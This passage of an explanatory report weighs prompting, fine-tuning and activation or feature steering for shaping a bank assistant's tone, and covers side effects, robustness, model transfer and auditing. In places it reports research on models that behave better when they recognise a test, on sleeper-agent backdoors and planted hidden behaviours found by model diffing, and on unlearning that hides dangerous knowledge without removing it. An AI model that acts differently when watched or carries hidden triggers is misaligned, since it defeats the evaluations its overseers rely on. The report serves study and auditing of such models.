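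Preventing all shifts in attention also removed most of the steering effect. The researchers therefore removed only the part of the vector that moved attention from important tokens to unimportant ones. This cut the loss of ability by a factor of five to seven and kept over 95% of the intended effect. The method does not apply directly to steering in the residual stream, which changes queries, keys and much else at once.

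Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, corrected the effect on refusals. They trained a direction u of length 1 and subtracted the part of the steering vector v that lay along it:

v* = v − (u · v)u

Li and Kasneci used training to find a direction whose removal would restore refusals of harmful requests, preserve the intended behaviour and avoid extra refusals of harmless requests. In all three models they tested, removing this direction restored most or all of the lost refusals, while removing the known refusal direction helped much less. They tested only three behaviours, which they chose because models respond to them strongly.

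These corrections suggest that the side effects of editing are avoidable, but each one protects something the researchers had decided to measure. The bank would have to know that its edit makes the assistant flatter customers before it could train a correction, so a forecast over many behaviours would be useful.

### Has anyone tested fine-tuning as broadly?

Fine-tuning also has side effects, so a long list of side effects from editing does not show that fine-tuning is safer. The steering studies described here mostly leave out fine-tuning. Sprejer and colleagues compared Auto Steer only with prompting, and Ong and colleagues measured only steering.

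SteerScope comes closest to a fair comparison, and it found that a tailored prompt had the best overall balance of effect and side effects. Yang and colleagues ran the same tests on steering, LoRA and full fine-tuning, including tests of social bias and truthfulness, but full fine-tuning covered only 20 of the 500 concepts because of its cost. SteerScope also doesn't measure whether a model takes more initiative or gives fewer examples, the kind of change that dominated the cross-effect matrix.

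The fine-tuning experiment with warm models measured errors, general ability and refusals, but left dozens of other behaviours unmeasured. We therefore don't know whether training a model to be formal changes more of its other behaviours than steering it does.

Researchers could use existing tools to measure the same cross-effects in fine-tuned models, because the scoring in the cross-effect matrix needs only a model's answers. They could train one LoRA for each behaviour and scale its added matrices up and down to get several strengths. The 67 training runs would cost under $200 on a small model, at less than $3 each, but generating and scoring more than 100,000 answers would cost much more.

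The bank could run a smaller test to inform its own decision. It would make three formal versions of the same model, one with a prompt, one with an edit and one with a LoRA, adjust them to be equally formal, and give each the same few hundred customer questions. It could then compare how often each version left out a fee warning, agreed with a customer's mistake, refused a harmless question or offered unrequested advice.

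## Does an edited profile hold when traits are combined, inputs change or the model is replaced?

Most of the comparisons so far tested steering on one trait at a time, in one model, with prompts similar to the examples used to make the edit. The bank wants to steer four traits at once, its customers can write anything, and it will eventually switch to a better model.

### Several traits at once

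Overlap between directions causes side effects and also makes edits hard to combine. Suppose two directions of length 1, for formality and brevity, have a cosine of 0.3. A push of 5 units along one raises the reading along the other by 1.5. If the bank pushes 5 units along both, each reading rises by 6.5, so strengths that the engineers calibrated separately are too high. If the cosine is −0.45, the pushes partly cancel, and each reading rises by only 5 − 2.25 = 2.75.

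Some real directions overlap even more. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) compared five tones in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and found a cosine of −0.45 between "concise" and "expert", and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". The trait vectors also differed in length by a factor of up to 2.8, so one trait can dominate when the vectors are added without rescaling.

In principle, engineers can correct for the overlap. If the cosine between two directions is c, pushing 5 / (1 + c) units along each raises both readings by exactly 5. For "concise" and "expert" that means 9.1 units along each, a bigger change to the activation that probably brings more side effects. The readings are also taken only at the edited layer, so the bank still has to test the answers. Testing five features at 14 strengths each takes 70 runs if the engineers vary one feature at a time, but 537,824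 if they test every combination.

Ghasemi and colleagues tested combinations of up to five traits. An AI judge scored each trait from 0 to 10, and the researchers combined the changes in score into a "geometric gain", which is their geometric mean, with a minus sign if any trait failed to improve. Rises of 4 and 1 give a gain of 2, while a rise of 4 and a fall of 1 give −2. The table compares a plain sum of difference-of-means vectors with ORBIT, the researchers' own method.

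| Model | Method | One tone | Two tones | Three tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | Sum | 2.52 | 0.44 | −0.13 |
| Llama, 3 billion | ORBIT | 2.76 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Sum | 3.31 | 1.18 | −0.02 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | ORBIT | 3.30 | 1.42 | 0.59 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Sum | 2.54 | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| Llama, 8 billion | ORBIT | 2.94 | 0.92 | 0.24 |

ORBIT takes the part of each activation that lies along the wanted traits and rotates it towards a combined target, without changing its length. It leaves the rest of the activation unchanged and skips tokens that already match all the traits. This helped, but with three tones the gain was still at most 0.59 points out of 10. The gain may be small partly because a reply can hardly be casual, cautious and expert at once. The researchers compared ORBIT with other steering methods but not with a prompt that lists the same tones.

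Steering each trait at a different layer does not avoid the problem. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) explains why. Engineers find each trait's direction in the activations of an unsteered model. The first edit changes the activations that later layers receive, so the directions applied there may no longer match their traits.

Another approach is to make the directions perpendicular before using them. As in Li and Kasneci's correction for refusals, engineers subtract the part of one vector that lies along the other. If the brevity and formality vectors have a cosine of 0.3 and engineers remove formality from the brevity vector, adding five times what remains raises the brevity reading by 5 × (1 − 0.3²) = 4.55 and leaves the formality reading unchanged. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) combines this method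 with limits on steering strength. Steering became more robust, but some interference remained. Warmth and sycophancy were especially hard to separate, apparently because some examples written to show one trait also showed the other. Fine-tuning for warmth had a similar problem.

However, *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that plain addition reliably combined the output language with other attributes, such as conciseness, when each vector had its own suitable layer and strength. Language and conciseness are largely unrelated, whereas the five tones conflict because they all affect word choice. The bank's formality and brevity are more like the tones. If the system prompt already handles a trait well, that trait doesn't need a vector that has to be calibrated against the others.

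### Unfamiliar inputs

A company that deploys an edit normally applies it at one fixed strength, whatever customers write. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested steering under that restriction on six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 families, with 2 to 13 billion parameters. The tests covered eight behaviours, including power-seeking, sycophancy, hallucination and refusal. They compared four ways to find a vector: a difference of means, two methods based on the main direction in which activations vary, and a classifier trained to separate examples with and without the behaviour.

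All the questions were multiple choice. The main score, APC, is the average probability that the model gives to the answer matching the target behaviour. If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 on three questions, the APC is 0.7. After fixing the strength on separate data, Ding and colleagues asked whether each method passed three tests:

- **Control:** APC reaches at least 0.70 and rises by at least 0.15, accuracy on the target behaviour rises by at least 5 percentage points, and results vary little between questions.
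- **Ability:** accuracy on general exams falls by no more than 2 percentage points.
- **Robustness:** APC keeps at least 80% of its value under the most damaging change to the prompt.

The overall verdicts cover only refusal, for two methods on four models. None of the eight combinations passed the control test. On every model, the difference-of-means method passed the ability test and the classifier-based method failed it. Only the difference-of-means method on Gemma 7B passed the robustness test.

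The control test is strict, so steering can fail it and still have an effect. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, steering with the difference of means raised APC for refusal from 0.65 to 0.77, which some companies would accept.

The effect was often fragile, though. On the hallucination task, the same method raised the same model's APC from 0.59 to 0.78, but adding a role to the prompt lowered it to 0.67. Relabelling the options from letters to numbers lowered it to 0.72. Encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, lowered it to 0.49, about what guessing would give. But on the 13-billion-parameter Llama model, adding a role raised APC for refusal from 0.75 to 0.86.

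These results are weak evidence about a bank's tone of voice. The models are old, and the tests measured the probability of choosing option A rather than how a model writes to a customer. Few customers write in Base64, and with the added role, the model was told that it was taking part in an evaluation of steering vectors. The main results also omit the unsteered model's score with that role, so the role may have changed the answers without weakening the vector. But the bank should copy the procedure. It should choose its steering strengths first, then keep them fixed while testing with its real system prompt, retrieved documents and badly typed messages.

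#### Why a vector can backfire

Steering can work well on average and still do the opposite of what the company wants on many inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that effects varied between inputs, partly because of accidental patterns in the data. For several concepts, reasonable changes to the prompt made a vector fail.

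*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) covers 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering made the wanted answer more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the questions (3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour). These figures include even slight drops in likelihood, so fewer answers would have changed.

Engineers compute a steering vector by taking the difference between activations with and without the behaviour for each pair of examples, then averaging these differences. If two pairs give (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with that average. If they give (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, so the vector represents neither pair well. Braun and colleagues found that vectors worked better when the differences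 agreed and when the two groups of activations overlapped less along the vector. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction approximates the behaviour poorly.

The bank can check agreement and overlap before it generates any steered text, but researchers disagree about how much these checks predict. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) confirms across several model families that better-separated activations go with better steering. Bas and Novak found that the size of the gap between the averages predicted almost nothing, though a large gap doesn't guarantee good separation if the activations are widely spread. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026), Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad found that occupation vectors in an 8-billion-parameter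 Llama model were stable and easy to tell apart but barely changed its answers. Poor agreement is therefore a reason to distrust a vector, but the bank still needs to test its vectors even when agreement is good.

Using more examples also makes the vectors more consistent. Braun and colleagues found that vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied widely from one random sample to the next, while those from 200 to 500 were almost identical.

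#### Adapting to the input

A vector can also pick up the topic of the examples used to build it. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) built vectors for ten concepts, first from a natural mix of topics and then from a set in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. The second set of vectors scored 46% lower. With their own method, which compares each concept with many others and removes the parts of the vector along which the other concepts vary more, the score fell by only 12%. If most of the bank's formal examples are about mortgages, the bank could use this method or simply collect examples about cards and overdrafts.

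A fixed vector also pushes equally hard whether or not the prompt already asks for the trait. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, instead split each activation into a part that carries the trait and a remainder, and multiply the first part by β:

h′ = h_rest + β·h_trait

With β = 2, the method doubles whatever signal is present. It generally had larger effects than added vectors on mathematics problems, but it did not always carry over to other tasks. For example, its range of control over emoji use was 77% smaller on general instructions than on mathematics problems.

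Nelwan and Wicaksono's method addresses the same problem by choosing which layers to steer for each question. In Aya, an 8-billion-parameter model, an existing method that steered the same layers for every question made the wanted answer less likely on three of six traits, excluding questions on which the model was already nearly certain. Choosing layers for each question avoided this. However, much of the benefit came from predicting whether the wanted answer was yes or no, and an open conversation about overdrafts has no yes-or-no answer to predict.

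### Long conversations

Models can drift from their instructions as a conversation continues. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. Steering software can apply the same adjustment at every token of every answer, but this may not prevent drift.

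Steered behaviour also fades as a conversation goes on. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues gave two models occupational roles in 30-turn conversations. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a role set by a vector alone faded about as fast as one set by a prompt. Using both made the role stronger at first, but it faded to the level of the prompt alone. In the Llama model, the role was weaker throughout with the vector alone than with the prompt.

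Xenos and colleagues had better results over 20 turns. Their vectors kept a score of 80% for expressing the concept in fluent text and eventually matched a system prompt, while other steering methods drifted.

Training can reduce the drift. *DIAL*, which was trained only on single answers, scored 0.65 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 2, in turns 2 to 10 of a conversation than on the same requests alone. When its developers added one to four unrelated earlier turns before half of the training requests, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns. The original version scored 0.75 at the tenth turn. If the bank uses a prompt instead, it can try a simpler method and have its software repeat the instructions every few turns.

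#### The assistant axis

Drift also depends on what the user talks about. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. They subtracted the average activations for these characters from the average for the model's ordinary manner. A model's position along the resulting direction, called the assistant axis, shows how close it is to its usual role.

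The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near their usual role when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position along the axis, but only about 10% of the change since its previous answer. A model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on its previous position.

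For a bank, a question about fees probably resembles the coding conversations. A conversation with a frightened customer about growing debts is closer to the therapy conversations, and that is where a bank has most reason to want a predictable assistant. Models that had moved away from the assistant role were also more likely to answer harmful requests, though the correlation was moderate.

Lu and colleagues limited the drift with "activation capping", which sets a minimum reading τ along the axis v:

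h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If v has length 1, τ is 4 and the reading is 1, the formula adds 3v and brings the reading up to 4. If the reading is already 6, nothing changes. Applying the formula at several layers cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that asked for a dangerous character, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The bank could try the same formula with a formality vector, so that the edit acts only when an answer becomes too casual.

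### Replacing the model

A feature number is specific to one SAE, and a vector is specific to the model it came from. Two models may both represent formality, but along different directions, so the same list of numbers can mean different things in each. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) demonstrates this with very small models that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. A vector from one model could have the opposite effect in another. The researchers corrected this by comparing the two models' activations to find how one set was rotated relative to the other, then rotating the vector to match.

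#### Fine-tuned and compressed versions

Transfer is easier when one model was trained from the other. *Gemma Scope* (2024) found that SAEs trained on Google's base Gemma 2 models largely carry over to the versions trained to follow instructions. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports the same, except at the deepest layer tested, for a diffusion language model, which does not write strictly from left to right.

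Vectors can also survive further training. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) swapped vectors that improve mathematical reasoning among the base, instruction-following and mathematics versions of the same Qwen models. In most cases, the vectors kept a worthwhile part of their benefit. One possible reason is that fine-tuning on mathematics mainly shifts a small subset of a model's features, as *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found in a Qwen model. A bank that fine-tunes an edited model can therefore start with the features it used before, but should recheck any that relate to the training data.

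Companies also compress models to make them cheaper to run, for example by pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied an existing SAE to pruned versions of Gemma 3 1B. The SAE failed to reproduce 1.1% of the variation in the original model's activations. With half the weights removed, that share rose to 2.4% for a pruning method called Wanda and 7.7% for a method that simply removes the smallest weights. The SAE remained usable after pruning with Wanda, but this test measured reconstruction, so the bank would still have to check that its strengths produce the same tone.

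#### Unrelated models

Engineers have to translate a vector to use it in a model with a different design. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes learning a linear map that carries a vector from a small model to a larger one in the same family. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, translated vectors across families, between Llama and Qwen models of 8 billion parameters. They trained a crosscoder, which resembles an SAE but describes two models with one set of shared features. To translate a vector, they found the shared features whose directions in Llama were closest to it, then took a weighted average of those features' directions in Qwen. A sycophancy vector translated from Llama caused Qwen to flatter users in much the same way.

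This is useful evidence that different models represent some traits similarly, but it is a laborious way to move four traits to a new model. The crosscoder needed 100 million matched pairs of activations, whereas the bank can compute a new difference of means from a few hundred examples. Some features also had no counterpart in the other model. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for American exceptionalism only in Llama and one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party only in Qwen.

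Even a vector recomputed for a new model needs new settings. Ding and colleagues chose a strength of 20 for three of their methods on most models, but 2 on Gemma 7B. Lu and colleagues capped activations in 8 of 64 layers in their Qwen model and 16 of 80 in their Llama model.

#### Redoing the work

The next table shows what the bank could keep when it changes models.

| Route | What it keeps | What it has to redo |
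|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text | Tests, and any wording that the new model interprets differently |
| Fine-tuning | The examples | Training and tests, if the new model allows fine-tuning |
| Difference of means | The paired examples | Vectors, layers, strengths, conditions and tests |
| SAE profile | The traits and wanted levels | The SAE if none exists, then features, strengths, conditions and tests |

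The bank budgeted 120 hours for moving an SAE profile to a new model, compared with 60 for fine-tuning and 50 for a prompt. A difference-of-means profile would probably take between 60 and 120 hours, because the examples can be reused but the engineers still have to calibrate the vectors together. An SAE profile may also have to wait until someone trains an SAE for the new model.

The bank can use the same test questions whichever route it chooses. Brennan and Cheong describe repeating the same tests across model versions and over the length of a conversation as "regression testing for personality". To do this, the bank would ask the same questions at the first, tenth and twentieth turns, on both the old model and the new one, before any customer uses the replacement.

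## Can an auditor tell what an edit does?

Suppose the bank's compliance officer receives the file behind the assistant. It names the model, the layer and the SAE, and then lists entries such as "politely declining, 0.8". She did not build the assistant, but she has to decide whether customers may use it. She can reasonably demand four things:

- a record of exactly what the engineers changed
- a correct account of what the change means for the assistant's answers
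- a bound on what else the change does
- a result that another team can reproduce

The table rates the three routes on each demand. The ratings are inferences from the available evidence, since nobody has run a controlled test of auditability.

| Demand | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Complete and readable | Complete if the bank keeps the examples, settings and weights, but too long to read | Complete and short |
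| Meaning | In plain words, though the model may not follow them | Partly recoverable by comparing the model before and after | Uncertain until someone tests the labels |
| Bound | Only from testing | Only from testing | Only from testing |
| Reproduction | Easy while the same model is available | Close, if the team has the same model, data and settings | Easy with the same model and SAE, doubtful with a new SAE |

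Editing can leave a clear record of what changed. If the engineers stored a fixed vector as a bias, the officer can subtract the old bias from the new one and check that the difference matches the vector in the file. She can do the same subtraction with a fine-tuned model, but she gets millions or billions of numbers she can't interpret.

An auditor can have a complete record of an edit and still not know what it does to the model. The refusal edit that O'Brien and colleagues tested clamped one feature at 12. Nobody could tell from that record that the model's score in school mathematics would fall from 83% to 36%.

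### Does the label match the effect?

A label based only on the texts that activate a feature or neuron can leave out what that feature or neuron adds to the answer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that adds "John" to the output when the text concerns either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the Gospel writer John. The automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

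Labels are often only moderately accurate, even about when a feature is active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) scored labels for SAEs with about 32,000 features by how well each label distinguished 100 texts that activated the feature from 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72 out of 1, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. Guessing would get about half the texts right.

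An SAE can also get a good average score while its most frequently active features, whose labels matter most, are hard to interpret. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that scoring a random sample of features gives a rarely active feature as much weight as one that is active all the time. They suggest weighting each score by how often the feature is active.

The best defence of labels is that engineers can test them by steering. Researchers have found that a neuron's apparent meaning can change depending on which texts they examine. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that steering avoids this problem because it is a causal experiment. If turning up a "baseball" feature makes the model talk about baseball, the label correctly describes what the feature does, whatever texts the analyst read.

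The compliance officer could run this experiment herself by collecting answers with and without the edit, hiding which is which, and asking someone who hasn't seen the label to describe the difference. If that person describes the edited answers as more formal, the result supports labeling the edit "more formal".

Passing the steering test is good evidence that the label is right, but weak evidence about the edit's other effects. It shows only that the edit makes answers more formal at that strength, on those questions. The person reading the answers may not notice that they have also stopped mentioning overdraft fees. The test also doesn't show how the edit works. The edit might make the model imitate legal documents, which would matter when a customer asks for a plain explanation of a contract.

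### Would another SAE contain the same features?

An SAE starts from random numbers, which training then adjusts. If the features it finds were simply the model's own concepts, the starting numbers shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the starting numbers.

Because the order of the features in an SAE is arbitrary, they first paired each feature in one SAE with one in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder and once for the decoder, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature with a similarity of at least 0.7.

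By this standard, two SAEs with 131,000 features for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model shared only 30% of their features. For a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, the overlap was 42%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for that model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

At least one of the features that failed to reappear was interpretable. It was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. The closest feature in the other SAE was active on fragments of words. A single SAE therefore probably misses some interpretable features that another would find.

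The overlap depends on the type of SAE. An older design, which penalizes feature activity instead of keeping a fixed number of features active, gave more stable results. Earlier studies of small SAEs for GPT-2 found more than 90% overlap. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. The effect of dictionary size is a problem for a bank, which needs a large dictionary to find a feature as specific as "request for a recommendation".

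The usual quality checks would not reveal the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. More data may never be enough. According to the paper's mathematical analysis, no amount of data can distinguish between two different sets of features that fit the activations equally well.

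#### The same edit under two descriptions

Ghosh and colleagues also describe two studies that make the low overlap less worrying. Lan and colleagues found that different SAEs cover similar regions of activation space even when their individual features differ. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and fall into small groups of directions that do recur.

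A small example shows what that would mean for an audit. Suppose one SAE has a feature with direction (1, 0), and another has two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Adding the first SAE's feature at strength 1 has exactly the same effect as adding the second SAE's features at strengths 0.8 and −0.6:

0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1, 0)

The model would behave identically, but one file would contain a single entry called "formal business writing" and the other two entries with different labels. The two studies therefore give reason to trust the edit but not its description, which is what the officer reads.

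The bank's invented profile changes five features. If they followed the Llama result, an auditor who trained a new SAE would expect to find one or two of them again. The bank should therefore keep a copy of the original SAE. To confirm the labels, an outside auditor should steer with the stored directions rather than look for the same features in another SAE.

### What the SAE leaves out

Feature steering adds the SAE's reconstruction error back to the model's activations, so the edited model keeps information that the features don't capture. The auditor can't see this information because she looks only at the features.

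Replacing a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction can make its predictions much worse. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) roughly estimated that, with the SAEs of the time, the predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team still saw no sign that the reconstruction error was going away.

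Even a small reconstruction error can contain the information an auditor needs. Suppose a reconstruction has length 3 and the error, at right angles to it, has length 0.6. The error accounts for about 4% of the activation's squared length. If the direction for "this customer wants a recommendation" lies almost along the error, a classifier reading the full activation might get 0.2 from the reconstruction and 0.6 from the error, so three quarters of the signal would be missing from the list of features.

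Smith and colleagues found evidence of such a loss in practice. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to detect harmful requests from a Gemma model's activations. Probes that read the full activations were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar attempts to disguise a request, but those that read only the SAE's reconstruction did significantly worse on the unfamiliar attempts.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct features either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they knew which features an SAE should find. Three of four leading types of SAE explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. SAEs may do better on real models, but nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against.

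### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

An audit file may also include a reason for the choice of layer, such as that formality "is represented at layer 17". The best evidence against relying on such claims comes from work on editing facts.

Researchers using ROME choose which layer to edit with a method called causal tracing. They add random noise to the model's representation of the subject's name, such as "Berlin Philharmonic", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. They then restore the original activation at one layer at a time. If the model gives the right answer again, they conclude that the restored layer helps it recall the fact.

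Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best at the layers that causal tracing identifies. They found almost no relationship between the tracing results and an edit's success. Edits often succeeded at layers where tracing had found little, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing results did.

A successful edit doesn't prove that engineers found where the model stores a fact, and knowing the location doesn't tell them where to edit. This may be because models store a fact in many places. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. The result for facts may not apply to tone, but a company that claims to know where a model stores formality should have to provide more evidence than a successful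 edit.

### The dispute over SAEs

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted its focus away from SAEs after working on them extensively. The team had expected a classifier built from a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary probe, because it would rely on real concepts rather than spurious correlations in the data. In the test with harmful requests, one feature was not enough to fit the training examples. A classifier with about 20 features fit them but did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

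Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a "game-changer" and researchers had probably invested too much in them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar result in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They also found that simpler methods did as well as SAEs at spotting poor data and accidental patterns.

Later that year, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a wider change of direction, from fully reverse-engineering models to solving specific problems and comparing every method with simple alternatives. In one of its examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test. Anthropic's researchers reduced this awareness with a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

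Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. It used to focus on decomposing models into interpretable components, but now prioritizes research that could help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

None of these teams calls SAEs useless, and Google DeepMind still recommends them for finding things nobody expected. *Position*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues, uses the same distinction to explain the mixed results, arguing that SAEs may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but are good at discovering unknown ones. If that is right, the bank has been considering SAEs for the wrong job. It already knows it wants formality, so a difference of means may serve it better. An SAE is more useful to the auditor, who is looking for effects nobody thought to list.

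#### Neurons instead of features

Goodfire, which once sold feature steering, now argues for studying neurons directly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, challenges the idea that models mix unrelated concepts in the same neuron for lack of space. Cammarata, who calls the essay a working hypothesis, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model have one main function.

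The following month, his colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a newer Qwen model that sends each token to a few of many specialised components, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using only that description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

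Independent research supports part of this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

Neurons are useful to an auditor, however untidy they are, because they are part of the model itself. Two auditors with the same weights will always examine the same neurons, and there is no reconstruction error. Paulo and Belrose's objection therefore doesn't apply to neurons. Labels are still a problem, as the neuron that adds "John" shows.

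An auditor may also have too many neurons to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, though these made up a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The reply also notes that Goodfire's test left out one component that is always active. When that component is counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 8%.

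testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on which texts Goodfire used, and asks for tests on system prompts, gibberish and attempts to trick the model. That is a fair request from a bank's point of view as well. A description that works on ordinary web pages may fail on the unusual message that gets the bank into trouble.

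### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can now partly work out what fine-tuning changed by comparing the model's internals before and after, a practice called model diffing. Before that, a fine-tuned model was clearly harder to audit than one with edited features, because nobody can tell what its new weights do by reading them.

One tool for this is the crosscoder, which can also translate vectors between models. Each of its features i has a direction in model A and another in model B, and the lengths of the two show which model uses it:

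Rᵢ = length in A / (length in A + length in B)

If the lengths are 0.9 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the original, R is 0.9, and fine-tuning probably added or strengthened the feature. A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally.

Jiralerspong and Bricken report that model diffing has helped to reveal the mechanisms behind emergent misalignment and "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. They also cite Anthropic's use of it to follow how Claude Sonnet 4.5 became better at recognising tests during training. They suggest that it could have caught an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 before the public saw it, though this is speculation.

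Crosscoders can also miss the features an auditor wants, which are those that belong to only one model. Training rewards features that help describe both models, so features specific to one appear late or not at all. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared a Llama model with a Qwen model, an ordinary crosscoder found one broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Their improved version, which reserves some features for each model, found several narrower ones, as well as the American exceptionalism feature in Llama.

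The improvement usually came with more false alarms. In a test with artificial data, the new version found more of the true differences but also flagged more features that were shared or matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a problem is worse than checking a false alarm.

Neurons allow a simpler comparison, because fine-tuning changes their weights but leaves each one in its place. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared every neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. When researchers had planted hidden behaviours in a model, the comparison helped an auditor find them. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had supposedly "unlearned" dangerous knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather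 than remove it, which a test of the models' answers alone could have missed.

A third tool explains activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. AI agents with this tool did better than those with other methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without seeing its training data. But the training rewards how accurately the activation is rebuilt, not whether the explanation is true, so an auditor should check these sentences as she would a feature's label.

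All of this narrows the gap between fine-tuning and editing, but most of the successes involve dramatic or planted behaviours. A model that has become warmer and makes 7 percentage points more mistakes has probably changed in subtler ways, and it is uncertain whether a comparison would show an auditor why. Fine-tuning also leaves training examples as evidence, which an edit may not, and researchers can sometimes trace a behaviour back to them.

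### How far can anyone bound the side effects?

If a feature's direction has length 1, clamping the feature from z_f to α moves the activation by exactly |α − z_f|. There is no such simple measure for fine-tuning many layers. However, later layers can turn a small movement into a large change in the answer, so an auditor can learn little from this distance about what a customer will read.

For behaviour, the only bound available comes from testing, and it works the same way for all three routes. Suppose the officer tests n independent conversations and finds no failures. The highest failure rate p that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, solves:

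(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

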